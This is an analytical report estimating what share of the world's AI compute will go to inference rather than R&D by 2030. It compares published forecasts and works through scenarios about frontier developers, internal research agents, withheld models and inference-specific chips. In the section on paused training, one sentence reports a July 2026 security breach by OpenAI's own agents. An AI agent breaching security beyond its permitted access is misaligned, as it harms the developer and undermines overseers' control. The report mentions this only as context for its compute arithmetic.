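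Chip rental rates are a more direct test. Hourly GPU rents rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, even though the stock of compute was more than doubling each year. At the old price, demand for chips must have grown faster than supply. If more efficient models had left chips idle, the chips' owners would have had to lower rents. Rents don't show how much of the demand came from inference, though, because developers were also competing for chips for R&D.

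Token use can keep growing even when capacity is short. Anthropic has already lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make large models more expensive, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon match the older large models. Customers would then use the largest models mainly for work that can justify the price, such as programming.

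Model size can affect inference capacity as much as the number of chips does. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models. Demand for some tasks is limited. A person who asks for directions or a short summary rarely wants ten of them just because they have become cheaper, so efficiency gains there would free chips for other work. Coding and research agents, however, can keep using more compute to check their work or try more solutions, as long as the results are worth the cost.

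## What share of AI compute would go to inference in 2030?

Inference would take about 59% of the world's AI compute in 2030 if frontier developers used 70% of the total and split their part evenly between inference and R&D. Changing only the developers' split moves inference's share between 45% and 73%. Most published forecasts fall in or near that range, but they cover different parts of the industry, and some measure power or spending instead of compute.

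### What the published forecasts count

McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* (December 2025) projects that demand for AI inference will grow from 20.9 GW in 2025 to 93.3 GW in 2030, while demand for training will grow from 23.1 GW to 62.2 GW. The Futurum Group, a research firm, forecasts spending on AI platform infrastructure. JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* covers data-centre workloads, and ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) covers external workloads, which probably means work that cloud companies' customers run.

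| Forecast | Measure | Inference share, 2025 | Inference share, 2030 | Inference passes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Futurum Group | Spending on AI platforms | 59% | 72% | 2024–25 |
| McKinsey | Gigawatts of AI demand | 48% | 60% | about 2026 |
| JLL | Data-centre workloads | under half | over half | 2027 |
| ABI Research | External cloud capacity | under half | under half | 2033 |

McKinsey's crossing date is calculated from its growth rates of 35% a year for inference and 22% for training.

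The forecast dates for when inference becomes the larger share of compute span almost a decade, largely because the forecasts cover different things. ABI Research's measure leaves out the hyperscalers' own search, advertising and recommendation systems, which are mostly inference. It probably includes the R&D that OpenAI and Anthropic do on rented chips. Inference could therefore already use most of the world's AI compute, even if it becomes the larger share of ABI's measure much later.

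The Futurum Group's measure is narrow too. Its figures imply a market of about $39 billion in 2025 and $149 billion in 2030, far less than the world spends on AI chips and data centres. The measure probably misses most of the R&D that developers do on their own chips, which would make its inference share too high for a worldwide estimate.

McKinsey's forecast comes closest to a worldwide split of compute, but its central figure is sensitive to assumptions about growth. McKinsey warns that smaller models, better chips and limits on new construction could slow growth to 4–7% a year. If only inference slowed that much, inference demand would reach just 25–29 GW in 2030, or about 30% of the AI total. The share would probably not fall that far, because shortages of power and permits would slow training as well.

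Inference's share of gigawatts can also differ from its share of H100e. McKinsey notes that data-centre owners can reuse older hardware for inference, and older chips need more power for the same compute. If the average inference chip needed 25% more power per H100e than the average training chip, McKinsey's 60% of gigawatts would be 55% of compute.

### AI 2027's forecast for a leading developer

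Dean forecasts the opposite trend for the leading AI company in the AI 2027 scenario. Serving's share in late 2027 is even smaller in the detailed figures than in the rounded figures used earlier to illustrate the definitions.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
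| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Monitoring counts as inference here because it means using a model that takes less compute to run to check what other models read and write. With monitoring included, inference falls from 36% of the company's compute in 2024 to 23% in late 2027.

The main cause is that AI agents take over much of the research. Once ideas and code are plentiful, progress depends on how many experiments the company can run, so experiments get the largest share of compute. The company also delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research. Compute for serving still grows, from about 80,000 H100e to 2 million, because the whole fleet grows 60-fold.

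Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Dean expected inference to take 35% of the leading company's compute in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, but OpenAI's actual share roughly doubled to about 50%. The forecast could still prove right later, since the large shift towards experiments comes only in 2027, when AI in the scenario becomes much better at research.

Even with this split, inference would use a large share of the world's compute. Dean expects the five leading US developers to use about 65% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. If all five divided their compute like the leading company and everyone else used 80% for inference, 43% of the world's compute would go to inference. That figure would fall to 36% if China's frontier developers, with another 12% of world compute, also divided theirs like the leading company.

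In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects training and inference compute to grow together, each by a factor of four to five a year. It reports that inference has received 60–80% of compute in the allocations large developers have disclosed, and it sees little reason for the two uses to diverge as long as developers can trade one for the other.

That pace is very unlikely to last until 2030. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while running, and projected that the largest runs of 2030 would be 1,000 times bigger. If the world's compute grows about 24-fold from the end of 2025, to the central estimate of 480 million H100e, a single run of that size would need all of it. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the requirement, but training would probably still have to grow more slowly than Epoch AI projected.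 The forecast is more useful for its prediction that training and inference will stay similar in size.

### Combining frontier developers with everyone else

A worldwide estimate has to account for two groups that use their chips differently:

inference share = (frontier developers' share of world compute × their inference share) + (everyone else's share × their inference share)

The three cases below assume that frontier developers use 70% of the world's AI compute in 2030 and that everyone else uses 80% of theirs for inference. Inference includes running the agents that developers' own staff use.

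| Developers' inference share | Calculation | Worldwide inference share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% × 30% + 30% × 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 70% × 50% + 30% × 80% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% × 70% + 30% × 80% | 73% |

The middle case has the most support. Inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and has since taken a larger share at Anthropic. Slower growth in compute should also favour inference. The main reason to expect a lower share is that automated research could create a large new demand for experiments.

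The next table applies the three cases to the low and high ends of the range for the 2030 total. Everything that isn't inference counts as R&D.

| Worldwide inference share | Inference, low total | R&D, low total | Inference, high total | R&D, high total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 120 million H100e | 140 million | 400 million | 490 million |
| 59% | 150 million | 110 million | 530 million | 360 million |
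| 73% | 190 million | 70 million | 650 million | 240 million |

The absolute amount of inference compute in 2030 depends more on total compute than on how it is split. Inference compute is 3.4 times larger with the high total than with the low one, but only 1.6 times larger in the last case than in the first.

R&D used 4 to 7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its compute grows at least tenfold by 2030 in every case in the table. Its share of total compute can still fall. If total compute reaches 480 million H100e in 2030 and inference takes 73% of it, R&D would use 130 million H100e, about 24 times the 2025 midpoint, but its share would fall from about 34% to 27%. A small difference in growth rates is enough to cause this, with R&D compute growing by a factor of 1.9 a year and inference compute by a factor of 2.0.

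In the middle case, inference gets 59% of AI compute in 2030, which is below the midpoint of the range for the end of 2025, about 65%. The share falls even though neither frontier developers nor other users move compute from inference to R&D. Frontier developers use a larger share of their compute for R&D than other users do, so the worldwide inference share falls as they take over more of the world's chips. A forecast that only extends the rise in inference at OpenAI or Anthropic leaves out this effect.

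The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Worldwide inference share |
|---|---|
| Middle case | 59% |
| Frontier developers use 38% of world compute, as at the end of 2025 | 69% |
| Frontier developers use 90% | 53% |
| Everyone else uses 60% of their compute for inference | 53% |
| Everyone else uses 90% | 62% |

How everyone else uses their chips was the largest uncertainty for 2025, but it matters much less for 2030 because they have only 30% of the compute. Their inference share could still be lower than 80%. ABI Research expects fine-tuning, in which companies adapt existing models to their own needs, to add to the growth of training. Deloitte cites an estimate that all the training done on a model after its initial training uses 30 times as much compute as that initial training. If companies outside the frontier do much of this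 later training, their inference share may be closer to 60% than 80%.

### Will frontier developers use 70% of the world's compute?

Frontier developers' compute would have to grow about 13% a year faster than the world's total AI compute for their share to rise from 38% to 70% in five years. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each would have 5–6 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, up from 1.9 GW and 1.4 GW a year earlier. All AI chips running worldwide will probably draw about 35 GW of IT power by then, so the two companies' combined share would rise from under a fifth to roughly a third in one year.

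OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to expand further. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share listing includes plans for its own data centres. The $567 billion is about 14 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. It is an upper figure for future spending, so it reflects what Anthropic is preparing for more than what it will use.

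Part of this growth is compute rented from other frontier developers, which doesn't raise the group's share. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. That compute was already counted in the frontier developers' total.

The group's share could also stay well below 70%. Epoch AI notes that demand for open-weight models may be surging, and much of that demand goes to companies outside the group. Google and Meta may also keep much of their compute for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. Dean's 65% figure for late 2027 depends on Google using 90% of its compute for frontier AI and Meta using 80%, up from roughly half at each in 2025.

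Epoch AI estimates that the group's share at the end of 2025 would have been up to about five percentage points higher if it had included the compute that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Including it would not have changed inference's share of AI compute worldwide.

### Agents that do the developers' own work

Internal inference is growing faster than any other use of compute for which figures exist. According to OpenAI, the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that spending grew at a similar rate, doubling about every month.

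The growth has come partly in jumps. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher using about $150 of tokens a day in June and most of July, and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, token use rises sharply when a better model becomes available and may grow slowly in between, so a monthly doubling rate is a poor guide to the next few years.

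By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday in its research organisation, Fortune (2026) reports. The heaviest users went through more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026).

These amounts are large for one employee but small relative to OpenAI's compute budget. If 2,000 researchers each used $1,000 of tokens a day for 250 days, their use would total $500 million a year at customer prices. If each dollar of tokens cost OpenAI 30 to 50 cents of compute, it would spend $150–250 million, or 0.3–0.5% of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026. The number of researchers and their average use are guesses, but even several times as much use would take only a few percent of the budget.

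Doubling every month for six more months would multiply that cost by 64 and bring it to between a fifth and a third of the same budget. The 2030 split will therefore depend heavily on where this growth levels off.

Dean gives a good reason to expect research agents to use a fairly small share of compute. They need chips to test their ideas, so beyond some point, running more agents leaves too little compute for experiments. In Dean's forecast, the agents' share levels off at 6% even though they have automated most of the research. AI-driven research at Anthropic may already have used about 6% of the company's compute in July 2026, although that figure could include experiments that agents launched.

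Other developments suggest a higher share. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Dean's 6% covers only agents that do research, but agents can also do work that needs few experiments, such as writing software, checking results or handling legal and financial tasks.

The next table shows how the three cases change if internal inference takes 6% or 20% of frontier developers' compute and counts as R&D rather than inference.

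| Developers' inference share | Worldwide inference share | With 6% moved to R&D | With 20% moved to R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% | 73% | 69% | 59% |

Reclassifying hardly matters at 6%, but at 20% it lowers each case by 14 percentage points, which takes the middle case from a clear majority for inference to a minority. With 480 million H100e in 2030, 14 points would be 67 million H100e, more than three times all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what every chip was doing in 2030 and still disagree on whether inference used most of the compute.

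### Withheld models and paused training

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use frees some of the compute that would have served customers. The effect on inference's share depends on how the developer uses that compute. In the middle case, suppose that developers use 44% of their compute to serve customers and 6% to run their own agents, and that withholding their best models halves the customer share to 22%.

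If they gave the freed chips to experiments, the worldwide inference share would fall from 59% to 44%. If they gave them to research agents, the share would stay at 59%, but customers would receive much less, and serving them would take 39% of the world's compute.

Withholding models for long would be expensive, because revenue from serving pays for much of the compute. A developer whose customers moved to a rival's newer model would have more trouble paying for its chips. Dean avoids this problem by assuming that the leading company's revenue still triples to $140 billion in 2027, even as serving falls to 13% of its compute.

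Pauses in training raise inference's share of compute, but short ones barely change a year's totals. According to The News International, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of GPU allocation by 59% after a security breach by its own agents in July 2026. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so if reinforcement learning normally used 20% of OpenAI's compute and every idle chip had switched to serving, inference's share for the year would have risen by less than one percentage point.

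The effect of a longer pause on the inference share depends on which kinds of work stop. Final training runs have used only about a tenth of R&D compute at OpenAI. In the middle case, frontier developers' R&D takes 35% of the world's compute, so at that ratio, halting only their final runs would free about 3.5%. Developers could easily use that for more experiments, which would leave the inference share unchanged.

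Halting all their R&D for six months would matter much more:

| What happens to the freed chips | Worldwide inference share for the year |
|---|---|
| They serve customers | about 77% |
| They stay idle | about 72% of the compute in use |

The first row assumes that customers want the extra capacity. They probably would if chips were scarce when the pause began. In a longer pause, demand might weaken because the models had stopped improving, and some chips would then stay idle or owners would order fewer new ones.

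### Chips and sites built for inference

Most inference now runs on the same chips as training, so a developer can move compute between the two within days. But a developer that buys chips built only for inference commits that capacity to inference for several years, even if it later wants to run more experiments.

Such chips can reduce inference's share of H100e for the same output. Dean forecasts a chip for 2027 with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200. The chip would count as 100 H100e but could produce about as much text as 200 H100s, because generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

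Suppose inference needs 59 million H100e on ordinary chips and R&D needs 41 million. Moving half of the inference to chips that need half as many H100e for the same work would cut inference to 44 million. Its share of the total would fall from 59% to 52%, with no change in what customers received. The real effect would be smaller, because arithmetic speed still limits how fast a model reads long prompts. Cheaper answers would also encourage people to use more, which could bring the share back up.

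Some inference chips might add capacity that training could not have used. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports that Positron AI makes low-power inference servers with commodity memory. Chips like these don't compete for scarce high-bandwidth memory. Positron says modular data centres can go from having land and power to producing tokens in 90 to 120 days. That doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection, but small sites can use pockets of spare power of little use to a large training cluster.

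The two-thirds figure in the title also comes from Positron, an inference-chip company that benefits if buyers believe most AI compute goes to inference. The figure matches the 2026 prediction that Deloitte took from the co-founder of another inference-chip company, so it adds little independent evidence about inference's share.

A power shortage would not necessarily favour inference. McKinsey points out that developers can put training in remote places with plenty of power, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Many inference sites have to be closer to cities, where it often takes longer to get a grid connection. Long agentic tasks weaken that constraint, since a user who waits an hour for a finished program won't notice a tenth of a second of network delay. As agents take over more of the work, developers can put more inference in the same remote places as training, and location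 will matter less to how they divide compute between the two.
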